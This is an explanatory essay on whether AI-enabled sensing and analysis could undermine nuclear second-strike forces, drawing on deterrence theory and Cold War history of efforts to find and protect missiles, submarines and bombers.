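# AI, the fear of a disarming nuclear strike, and how states protect their arsenals

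## What keeps a nuclear force safe from a first strike?

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an opponent from attacking by threatening to answer with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if enough of those weapons would survive an attack and someone could still order their use. For some eighty years states have tried to ensure this, mostly by putting missiles in concrete shafts, moving them around or sending them to sea. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make hidden weapons easier to find and attacks on them easier to plan. A state that fears this may build more weapons or prepare to fire them sooner, even if its rival could not disarm it.

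A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called it the cornerstone of deterrence in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, because while two rivals both have it, striking first would be suicidal for either. This creates crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Arms-race stability is the peacetime counterpart, in which neither side has a strong reason to enlarge or improve its forces in response to the other.

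Counterforce means aiming at an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems instead of its cities. Its most ambitious form is a disarming first strike, meant to destroy so much of the opponent's force that it cannot retaliate effectively. Damage limitation is the more modest aim of reducing the harm an opponent's weapons could do, by destroying them before launch or intercepting them afterwards. Both aims require much the same accurate missiles and good sensors, so an opponent may find it hard to tell one from the other. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), argue that counterforce weapons could protect American forces, allies and territory if a war came, but concede that the same weapons could set off arms races.

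### Silos, launchers, submarines and bombers

Since the early 1960s, the United States has kept what the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* calls a triad: intercontinental ballistic missiles on land, ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. Russia also has a triad, and China has a smaller one. Britain relies only on submarines.

A silo is an underground shaft that holds one missile. Its position is known because satellites can photograph its construction, so the missile's survival depends on hardening, which means protection with concrete, steel or depth against nearby explosions. How well hardening works depends on the attacker's kill probability, the chance that one weapon destroys a given target. Lieber and Press, in the Belfer Center brief, estimate that a warhead from an American submarine missile had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in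 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017, because guidance had improved so much. Having many silos still helps, because an attacker has to use at least one warhead on each. A state can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands.

Mobile launchers are large vehicles that carry, raise and fire a ballistic missile. They depend on concealment, since a near miss that a silo would withstand could wreck one. Crews hide them under netting, beneath bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. They can also deceive an opponent, for instance with dummy vehicles that draw its attention and perhaps its warheads. Russia and China use mobile launchers, but the United States does not. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Lalwani's co-author, told 80,000 Hours that Americans would not have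 accepted nuclear missiles on their roads.

Ballistic missile submarines are the best-hidden part of a nuclear force. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for them, but the ocean is noisy and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern boats are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. But China's first Type 094 boats were about a hundred times as loud as the quietest American or Russian ones, according to one estimate cited in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The later boats are probably quieter, but in a war China would probably still keep its submarines in defended waters near its own coast.

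Bombers on the ground are easy to destroy, and their airfields are well known. On 1 June 2025, conventionally armed Ukrainian drones destroyed seven Russian Tu-95 bombers at two bases, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) recount in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*. The usual remedy is dispersal. American crews practise moving between many small airfields in a crisis, which gives an attacker more places to hit. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that dispersal may fail against an opponent that has enough long-range weapons to hit many airfields at once, or that can find aircraft faster than they can take off.

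### The American, Russian and Chinese forces in 2026

Those three surveys belong to the Nuclear Notebook, a series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. The researchers use official data, press reports and commercial satellite images, and trust their American figures most and their Chinese figures least. In the table, a stockpile means the warheads that a military holds for use. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational bombers or other delivery systems.

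| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled warheads | about 3,700 | about 4,400 | about 620 |
| Deployed warheads | about 1,770 | about 1,796 | about 34 |
| Intercontinental missiles on land | 400, in 450 silos | about 324, in silos and on mobile launchers | 475 launchers, over 300 of which may have missiles |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | about 60 | about 60 | about 20 |

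The figure of 34 for China comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), an online table since updated for 2026. Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement bring the American total to about 5,042 and the Russian total to about 5,420. Worldwide, about 2,100 warheads are on high alert, all of them American, Russian, British or French.

For a state worried about a first strike, where its warheads are matters as much as how many it has. Some 800 of the 1,770 deployed American warheads are normally at fixed, known sites: 400 in silos, 300 at bomber bases at home and about 100 at air bases in Europe. The rest are assigned to submarines. Eight to ten of the 14 submarines are usually at sea, carrying an average of about 90 warheads each, so an attacker would have to search open water for roughly 720 to 900 warheads. Only four or five of those submarines are on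 full alert in their patrol areas; the others would need hours or days to join them.

Russia's silos and bomber bases are just as visible, and analysts watch its mobile launchers' garrisons from space. Its silo and submarine missiles can be launched within minutes, but it seems to keep its roughly 1,794 warheads for shorter-range weapons in central storage.

China looks the most exposed of the three in peacetime. It keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, in regional depots and a central store in the Qinling mountains. It has one confirmed nuclear bomber base. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six of its missile submarines in port or at the shipyard, although the Pentagon believes that at least one is usually on patrol. However, Kristensen and colleagues think an attack would more likely follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to join warheads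 to missiles. They judge that, with Chinese launchers in tunnels spread across vast mountain areas, even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles.

### What a disarming strike would have to do

A state trying to disarm one of these forces would first have to find the weapons, and a nearly complete list may be useless. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, sets the standard at destroying "almost all" silos, mobile launchers and submarines, so that whatever survives is too little to deter. Winter-Levy sets it higher, arguing that one surviving submarine is probably enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Much of the disagreement over AI and deterrence is about which standard to use, because a sensor network that finds nine submarines in ten would be a remarkable achievement by Pimpale's standard but would leave the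 attacker facing catastrophe by Winter-Levy's.

An attacker that finds a mobile weapon has to keep track of it until a warhead arrives, and a land-based missile takes a little under half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be up to 20 kilometres away by then, somewhere inside a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow that down, but the attacker must either keep watching and redirect its weapons in flight or saturate the whole area with warheads. The area grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts the area to a quarter, which is much of the appeal of better sensors and faster analysis.

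An attacker would also have to strike everything at nearly the same moment, because an attack on either the silos or the submarines would warn the other. The AI Frontiers article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) says that attackers today lack the locations of all opposing launchers and submarines, as well as missiles precise and fast enough to destroy silos before the missiles inside can launch. If Lieber and Press's accuracy estimates are right, precision is less of an obstacle than speed, because even a warhead certain to destroy a silo achieves nothing if the missile inside has already launched.

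An attacker would also try to disrupt nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects attack and orders nuclear use. (American doctrine, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, uses the phrase only for the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations.) The American network has more than 150 separate systems, from infrared satellites that watch for launches to airborne command posts, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Even if an attacker cut the links, the state might still retaliate. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leadership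 was dead. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack on command systems would be most useful for gaining time while other weapons destroyed their targets. Even that would be a gamble, because an attacker can't test the malicious code on the real network without risking discovery, and a state that found it might think a war was starting.

Finally, the attacker has to stop the missiles that survive the strike. Missile defences would have only minutes to track them through space, tell warheads from decoys and hit them. They would fail against a full Russian salvo, but they might stop a few missiles from a force that had already been mostly destroyed. So even a defence that looks weak by itself can seem threatening as the last stage of a first strike.

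### Three kinds of AI

Different AI technologies could affect these tasks in different ways. The most direct is software that analyzes sensor data, which would mainly help an attacker find weapons and keep track of them. Winter-Levy says that the United States probably already collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and other data than its analysts can process. Software trained on pictures of missile launchers, which China displays in parades through Beijing, could sort that material far faster and shrink the area that an attacker has to search.

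Software that advises decision-makers summarises intelligence, compares options or recommends a course of action. It affects how quickly and how well leaders judge what is happening, but it does not find submarines. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes 2025 Senate testimony by General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. It is hard to say how far other states have gone. The 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes growing uncertainty about how much AI the nuclear powers are building into their command systems.

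The third kind is a general-purpose system that speeds up weapons research and production. It could in principle help with every task at once, through better sensors, faster missiles and cheaper interceptors. The AI Frontiers article suggests that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. That forecast is as much about laboratories and factories as about software, and any advantage would depend heavily on whether the other side gets the same help.

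### Being vulnerable and believing it

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. That seems right, but leaders act on what they believe about those capabilities, which they may overestimate or underestimate. A force's vulnerability depends on how many weapons an attacker would find, how many it would destroy, and whether the survivors could still fire and get through the attacker's defenses. No state can know this before an attack, so its leaders have to judge from partial knowledge of their own weaknesses and even poorer knowledge of a rival's sensors, software and plans.

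A state can fear for its arsenal more than the danger warrants, as Russia does. Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads on land, at sea and at bomber bases, and Winter-Levy doubts that even a vastly expensive American missile defence could stop an arsenal of that size. Yet Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia's leaders have long been convinced that American missile defence poses a real future risk to their ability to retaliate. A state can also make the opposite mistake, since its navy may trust submarines that an opponent has secretly learned to follow. AI makes both mistakes easier because satellite photographs can reveal a new silo field but not a better detection algorithm.

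## Why can one state's search for safety make another feel less safe?

No world government protects states from one another, so each must protect itself, and the precautions it takes can frighten its neighbours. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that fear attack gather power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle" begins even if everyone wants only safety.

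The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a person can bar the windows against burglars without alarming anyone else, but states seldom have such harmless options. Between the world wars, Britain wanted a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever the British intended. Intentions can also change, because a government that means no harm cannot bind its successors.

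### Offence, defence and nuclear weapons

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell a rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy and take than to protect and hold. When defence has the advantage, a state can make itself much safer while making others only slightly less safe. If the weapons can also be told apart, a peaceful state can arm without causing alarm, and a state planning an attack reveals its intentions by the weapons it buys. A line of forts cannot occupy a neighbour's land, but it can still threaten other states. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister said that fortifications in the west would keep France out, and that the countries of central Europe would then change their foreign policies.

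Nuclear weapons turn these terms around. Because a state's safety rests on the threat of retaliation, the ability to retaliate is defensive, and anything that would let a state escape retaliation is offensive, including missile defences around its cities. Hardening a silo reassures both sides because it makes nobody's first strike easier. Very accurate warheads are alarming because they can destroy the other side's silos. Jervis combined his two variables into four situations, each with a nuclear version:

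| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Most dangerous: both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other | A milder dilemma: both rely on land-based missiles that are hard to destroy |
| **Offence and defence look different** | Attack is tempting, but preparations give warning: both rely on submarines that the other can find | Safest: both rely on submarines that neither can find |

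Jervis saw missile submarines as defensive for two reasons. Their missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were not the main weapon against other submarines. If Lieber and Press are right about how accurate U.S. submarine missiles have become, the first reason no longer holds for the United States, though the second still does. A state has to find submarines before it can sink them, so Jervis suggested that a state content with the status quo could choose not to research anti-submarine warfare.

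Jervis saw two difficulties with this. A navy has to study submarine hunting to know whether its own submarines are safe. It may also need to hunt ordinary attack submarines. In the 1970s, some American officials were planning for a long European war in which Soviet submarines would threaten Atlantic shipping. Jervis thought a force could protect the shipping without endangering Soviet missile submarines, but that it would be difficult to design.

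### Sensors with two uses

AI creates much the same problem on land. China has conventionally armed ballistic missiles that can hit military targets in Japan. In a war, the United States would want to find their launchers using satellites, drones and image-recognition software. Trained on different pictures, the same software could look for launchers that carry nuclear missiles. A Chinese planner could not tell which pictures the Americans had used, and even if the Americans answered honestly, they could retrain the software later. Jervis expected peaceful states to get some warning of aggression because offensive weapons take time to build and are hard to hide, but a software update to existing satellites and drones might give no warning.

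The overlap goes well beyond image recognition. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, argue that the United States is seeking the ability to defeat enemy nuclear forces, including through missile defence, submarine hunting, surveillance, cyberattack and conventional precision strikes. Most of these also have ordinary military uses. Lieber and Press add that protecting oneself from another state's nuclear weapons and neutralising its deterrent describe the same behaviour.

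Saying what a system is for may not help much. The United States has long said that its homeland missile defences are meant for a few missiles from North Korea or Iran. Yet China sees them as a long-term threat to its ability to retaliate, according to Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (MAD is mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.)

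### The fear of being struck first

In a crisis, the dilemma becomes a matter of timing. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

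A small calculation shows when such a fear could make a nuclear strike look sensible. Suppose a leader can strike now or wait, and that peace costs nothing. Being struck first would cost 100, in some unit of harm. Striking first would cost 80, because the rival's surviving weapons would hit back. If *q* is the chance that the rival will attack, waiting has an expected cost of 100 × *q*, while striking costs 80 for certain. Striking is better only if

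100 × *q* > 80, or *q* > 80%.

Now suppose that better counterforce weapons would destroy more of the rival's arsenal, reducing the loss from striking first to 30. The threshold falls to 30%. A much weaker suspicion is now enough to justify an attack, even if the rival is no more hostile than before.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk" and gave a general formula:

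critical risk = (value of no nuclear war − value of striking first) ÷ (value of no nuclear war − value of being struck first)

With values of 0, −80 and −100, this gives 80%. The formula also covers cases where the leader loses something even without a nuclear war. Suppose the leader is losing a conventional war, and defeat has a value of −40. With the old weapons, the threshold drops to 40 ÷ 60, or about 67%. With the new ones, striking has a value of −30 and waiting has a value of −40 at best, so striking looks better even if the rival would never have attacked.

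The rival's threshold also changes. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed them easily, so they would have added little to American retaliation, but they would have made an American first strike much more damaging. Soviet leaders would then have had more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an attack. Suppose one state's new counterforce weapons raise the rival's cost of being struck first from 100 to 160, while a first strike would still cost the rival 80. The rival's threshold falls from 80% to 50%, even though the rival has done nothing.

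Protecting weapons has the opposite effect. If a state hides its missiles so well that a rival would lose 100 by attacking, as much as it would lose by being attacked, the rival gains nothing by striking first, even if it is sure that war is coming.

Schelling asked whether fears of this kind feed on each other. He found that they do not if both players calculate calmly and know the basic risks. In one of his examples, each side has a 20% chance of attacking through error or irrationality, and both still do best to hold back. If either side's chance rises above 50%, both choose to attack, though both would have preferred peace. Fear builds up gradually only when Schelling assumes that the players react nervously instead of calculating, so that each one's fright makes him more likely to attack and frightens the other further. Schelling also concluded that a state can gain by visibly limiting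 its own ability to achieve surprise, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

These sums leave out other choices real leaders have, such as negotiating, dispersing their forces or backing down. Leaders also don't know *q*, and nobody can confidently forecast the harm a nuclear war would do. The numbers can also make a first strike seem like a way to avoid catastrophe, but if 100 stood for 100 million deaths, the improved strike would still mean 30 million deaths. Ellsberg called his framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

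History gives some reason to think leaders are more cautious than the calculations imply. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that crises have occurred between small nuclear powers and great powers able to disarm them, and that none ended in a disarming strike. He credits conventional deterrence above all, along with alliances, norms and geography. But such crises have been few, and it could now take less to prompt a disarming strike than it used to, even though none has happened yet.

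### A crisis can be safer after an arms race

Crisis stability and arms-race stability can move in opposite directions because they depend on different comparisons. Jervis asked whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on offence, which mostly affects arms races. He also asked whether it is better to attack or to wait, given the forces both sides already have, and the answer to that matters most in a crisis.

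Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that worry about surprise attack can be a reason to have more missiles, contrary to the usual case for disarmament. Suppose two states have 20 single-warhead missiles each, and each warhead has a 50% chance of destroying one enemy missile. A first strike with all 20 would leave the victim with about ten. If they had 200 each, about 100 would survive. If a state needs 50 surviving missiles to threaten convincing retaliation, the smaller forces are more dangerous in a crisis, even though building up to 200 would mean an arms race.

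Two states might add no missiles for a decade while one steadily improves the software that searches for the other's launchers. The side with the better software would then have more to gain from striking first, and anyone who looked only at the number of weapons would miss this change.

### Frightened or aggressive?

This reasoning assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe, which leaders often refuse to believe of a rival. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear it. Leaders who think this way assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. When a rival arms in response to their buildup, they take that as proof of hostility and arm further. Jervis called this the spiral model. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser argues that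 the security dilemma gives the model a rational foundation, so two states that seek only security can end up competing even when both act rationally.

In the deterrence model, the opponent wants to expand and treats restraint as weakness, so concessions invite further demands and firmness prevents war. Jervis's example is Britain in the 1930s, which was so worried about provoking Germany needlessly that it treated Hitler as if his grievances were limited.

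Each model's remedy does harm if the other model fits the opponent. Firmness frightens an insecure state into arming, and reassurance gives an aggressive one time and confidence. A state often can't tell from an opponent's behaviour which kind it faces, because both kinds buy missiles. Jervis hoped the type of weapon would give a clue, but this clue is less useful if the important purchases are sensors and software with several uses. A state can also be ambitious and frightened at once, wanting to change a border while fearing for its arsenal.

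### Should the United States try to limit damage from China?

In 2016, Glaser and Steve Fetter applied this reasoning to American policy and concluded that the United States should not try to keep its ability to destroy much of China's nuclear force.

China then had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, some 20 in silos and 25 on mobile launchers. Glaser and Fetter thought that an American first strike would destroy nearly all the silos, but that the mobile missiles would probably survive if China dispersed them early in a crisis. They assumed that a fifth of the survivors would fail at launch, which would leave China able to fire 20. If the United States aimed two interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor had a 30% chance of success, about ten warheads would get through. Decoys or attacks on American radars would let through most of the others. Ten warheads on the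 ten largest cities would in effect end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of American output.

Glaser and Fetter also judged that being able to limit damage would add little to deterrence, because American and Japanese conventional forces could deter a large Chinese attack on Japan, and the risk of escalation to nuclear war would add to their effect. But the ability would give the United States a reason to attack early in a crisis, before China dispersed its launchers. China would then have reasons to use some weapons early, to let field commanders order a launch, or to adopt launch on warning.

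Lieber and Press worry about a different danger, that a nuclear-armed enemy will be losing a conventional war. Starting a nuclear war against a superpower makes no sense in peacetime, but a leader whose command posts are being bombed may think restraint is more dangerous. NATO planned from the mid-1960s to use nuclear weapons if Soviet-led armies were winning in Europe. Lieber and Press argue that strong counterforce might persuade such a leader to take a "golden parachute" instead of escalating, and would give the United States better options if he escalated anyway. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they advise the United States to improve its counterforce and avoid reducing its arsenal. They accept much of the spiral model. They concede that American efforts are inherently threatening, and they warn against reading a rival's build-up as a sign of aggression, but they think the protection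 counterforce offers justifies the threat it poses to rivals.

Their case applies better to North Korea than to China. As Ludvik points out, their analysis of how well sensors could watch North Korea's roads does not apply to countries as large as Russia and China, and their evidence on submarines comes from the Cold War. Even against North Korea, counterforce might backfire. A leader who expects to lose both the war and the arsenal has a reason to fire while he still can, unless someone offers him a safe way out, which no weapon can provide.

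Glaser and Fetter's argument is weakest on mobile launchers. If better surveillance let the United States destroy 20 of the 25 launchers in their example, only about two warheads would get through. They did not assess stealthy drones or networked ground sensors. They also assumed China would take sensible precautions, though they admitted the Soviet Union had not. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long replied that damage limitation is far more plausible in a long arms race than Glaser and Fetter allow.

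The growth of China's force has nonetheless strengthened Glaser and Fetter's case. They expected China to have slightly more than 100 intercontinental missiles by 2030, but by 2026 it may already have had more than 300 loaded in their launchers. For no more than ten warheads to reach the United States, an American strike would now have to destroy roughly nine in ten of the loaded missiles, even if missile defence stopped some of the rest. Pursuing damage limitation against China therefore looks unwise unless AI dramatically improves the search for launchers.

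*Two Myths about Counterforce*, published in War on the Rocks, goes further, arguing that the United States should stop targeting Chinese and Russian nuclear forces, command systems and leaders because enough weapons would survive to make such strikes pointless. If that is right, the United States would give up little protection by changing its policy. But target lists are secret, so China and Russia could not easily check that the policy had changed. The United States would also still want many of the same satellites, submarine-hunting forces and search software for conventional war.

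## How did the superpowers react when their forces looked vulnerable in the Cold War?

In the mid-1950s the United States relied on bombers to deliver nearly all the nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, feared that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) recounts his argument that retaliation required planes, weapons, refuelling, bases, communications and routes through enemy defences, and that a force lacking any one of these could not retaliate.

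The Air Force responded by keeping about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. For much of the 1960s it also kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air day and night. In 1966 one of them collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain, and two of its four hydrogen bombs scattered plutonium over the countryside. The Air Force ended the flights after another bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968.

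For years, American strategists feared a disarming strike from the Soviet Union, whose own forces were probably easier to disarm. Most RAND analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had hidden and protected its bombers far better than the United States had. But American intelligence officers had interviewed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and had located many Soviet bases. Spy planes and, from 1960, satellites found more. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew this, wrote in 1960 that Soviet crews needed six to eight hours just to load their planes, which made them "sitting ducks". During the 1960s the Soviet Union reduced this vulnerability by building hardened silos and learning to launch missiles within minutes.

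### 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters

By the 1970s Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten American missile silos. Politicians and strategists warned of a "window of vulnerability", a period when the Soviet Union could destroy most of the silos and the United States did not yet have a safer place for its missiles. Such a strike could have destroyed the most accurate American weapons, but the submarines at sea would have survived and been able to retaliate.

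In 1979 President Jimmy Carter chose to hide 200 new ten-warhead missiles, called the MX, among 4,600 concrete shelters. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters about a mile apart. A huge truck would move the missile and 22 decoys around the cluster so that Soviet observers could not tell which shelter held the real one. To be sure of destroying all 200 missiles, the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter.

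The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, examined the plan in *MX Missile Basing* (1981). It assumed that each Soviet warhead had an 85 percent chance of destroying its shelter. If the Soviet Union had no more warheads to spare than there were shelters, then

surviving missiles = missiles × (1 − 0.85 × warheads ÷ shelters)

Against 2,700 warheads, about 100 of the 200 missiles would survive. But OTA estimated that, if recent trends continued, the Soviet Union could have 7,000 warheads available for this attack by 1990. It could then hit every shelter once and 2,400 of them twice. If each warhead succeeded or failed independently, only about 17 missiles would survive. For 100 to survive, the United States would need about 360 missiles and 8,250 shelters. Including ten years of operation, the cost would rise from $43.5 billion to $62.4 billion in 1980 dollars.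 Because construction was so slow, the United States would have had to choose the number of shelters by about 1983, years before it knew how many warheads it would face.

The plan also depended on decoys that matched the real missile's weight, metal content and dozens of other detectable features. A single method of telling decoys from real missiles would have exposed the whole force. OTA thought that the deception might well work but that doubts could linger even after successful tests.

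The shelters would have occupied 47 valleys in Nevada and Utah, according to EBSCO, an online reference publisher. Local politicians welcomed the jobs at first, but opposition grew. OTA expected up to 250,000 people to move into thinly populated areas and thought that thousands of square miles of grazing land might become useless. Ronald Reagan attacked the scheme as a presidential candidate, and Time's *Wanted* reported that critics thought it technologically dubious and ridiculously expensive. Reagan cancelled it in October 1981.

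The alternatives were not much better. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Peacekeeper by Fits and Starts*, planners had considered silos on the southern sides of mesas, where missiles coming over the North Pole would struggle to hit them. But the Soviet Union might have blown the tops off the mesas and buried the silos in radioactive rubble. OTA thought small submarines would work, but probably not before 1990. Launching on warning could save some $20 billion, but would leave a president only minutes to decide on nuclear war.

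In a November 1982 address (Reagan Library, 1982), Reagan proposed putting 100 missiles in "superhard" silos in Wyoming. Congress refused to pay for that plan too. From 1986 the Air Force put 50 MX missiles in old Minuteman silos, the same kind whose weakness had started the search. By then a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, had argued that the silos' weakness mattered less when considered alongside the bombers and submarines. The United States regained some confidence by reassessing the danger, although the silos were still vulnerable.

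The Americans were trying to protect their missiles, but Soviet planners had reason to worry about the MX wherever it was based, because its accurate warheads threatened Soviet silos. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was later released in part, describes evidence that Soviet analysts saw the MX and other new American weapons as the makings of a first-strike force.

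### The hunt for Soviet submarines

Many Western analysts thought submarines and mobile missiles had made a disarming strike impossible. Long and Green argue that the United States was much better at finding both than those analysts believed.

Early Soviet missile submarines had to enter the Atlantic to bring the United States within range, which meant passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy listened for them with networks of underwater microphones. At a certain depth, temperature and pressure bend sound back towards the same layer of water, so it can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. The microphones gave only a rough position, so aircraft or a quiet American submarine then searched the area. The submarine might follow the Soviet boat for the rest of its patrol. In 1970, American submarines collided at least three times with the boats they were following.

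Other intelligence came from intercepted signals and, reportedly, from taps on Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and had attack submarines following those at sea. He believed the Navy could have done "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarine force at very short notice.

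The Soviet Union normally had only 15 to 18 percent of its missile submarines on patrol or in transit, according to the Advisory Board. Warheads aimed at ports could have destroyed most of the rest. The Americans therefore had to track far fewer submarines than the Soviets had, although even one that escaped could have destroyed several cities.

Soviet leaders knew something of these operations from the Walker spy ring, which sold them US Navy secrets. They built quieter submarines, and from the 1970s they deployed the Delta class, whose longer-range missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet Union. Soviet ships and aircraft could defend these waters, known as bastions. The bastions were also too shallow to contain the deep layer of water that carried sound to the American microphones.

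The US Navy adapted in turn. It towed long lines of microphones closer to the bastions, developed listening devices it could lay quickly in a crisis, and tried to detect Delta submarines as they left port. Civilian experts doubted that it could hunt submarines successfully in defended Soviet waters. Long and Green disagree, partly because Soviet behaviour suggested that Moscow, which had spies inside the Navy, took the threat seriously. That behaviour is good evidence of Soviet fear, but weaker evidence that the Navy could have sunk all the submarines at once in a war.

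### Mobile missiles

In 1985 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-25, an intercontinental missile on a mobile launcher. It was also developing the SS-24, which travelled by rail. That July, Reagan ordered an urgent effort to find and attack such weapons. According to an official history of the National Security Agency, the requirement was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. A strike that just met this requirement would have limited the damage from retaliation but left a quarter to half of the missiles.

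An SS-25 launcher weighed more than 100 tons, so it could use only certain roads, and it travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards. Long and Green suggest that American analysts could have learned how the launchers usually moved by intercepting the convoys' radio messages. If a crew reported being at a coded location, and analysts had already used satellites to match that code to a launch site, the message would reveal the launcher's position. The US Air Force was also studying how to retarget its missiles quickly, and in 1988 its analysts thought it could retarget ten in just under 12 minutes.

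The evidence for mobile missiles is thinner than for submarines. Censors removed two full pages on mobile missiles from the NSA history. One account of American success against the SS-24 comes from a Russian officer who relied on the Western press. The most ambitious American tool was a stealth drone meant to watch launchers continuously from inside Soviet airspace, but the United States cancelled it before it entered service.

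Sceptics point to the 1991 Gulf War, when some 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers produced no confirmed kills. Long and Green reply that the United States had barely studied the Scuds' hiding places beforehand. The Iraqis also avoided radio, and slow aircraft with conventional bombs needed much more precise locations than nuclear missiles would. These are good reasons not to treat the Scud hunt as decisive evidence, but they do not show that a hunt for SS-25s would have succeeded.

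Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike could have worked at any particular time. They make a strong case that hiding nuclear forces was harder than most experts thought, but they do not show that the Soviet Union had lost its ability to retaliate.

### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

Surviving missiles would have been useless without launch orders. The Advisory Board believed that no more than three Soviet political leaders could authorise nuclear use and that they might have under ten minutes to do so. Long and Green also cite a claim that American intelligence had once found a way to block the Soviet high command's orders to its nuclear forces, but the Soviet Union apparently fixed this weakness.

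The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which entered service in 1985, so that it could retaliate even if it lost its leadership. According to former Soviet officers, the high command would activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the crew of a deep bunker lost contact with the high command, the crew could launch special rockets. These would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had considered removing the crew, but the government kept people in the system.

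Perimeter could have made a crisis safer by letting leaders wait out a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation did not depend on their survival. But sensors or a frightened crew could still make a mistake, and today's proposals for automated retaliation carry the same risk. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter Americans who didn't know about it from trying to kill the Soviet leadership.

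### Operation RYAN and its computer

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, told its officers that the Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then began Operation RYAN, named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", and ordered their officers abroad to look for signs of such preparations. By 1983 KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

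Moscow later asked its London station to watch banks, slaughterhouses and post offices. The officers there did not believe an attack was close, but they sent what headquarters wanted. One reported a local appeal for blood donors, and Moscow praised the report. The Advisory Board describes a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more signs of war, and the resulting reports, stripped of context, made them more anxious.

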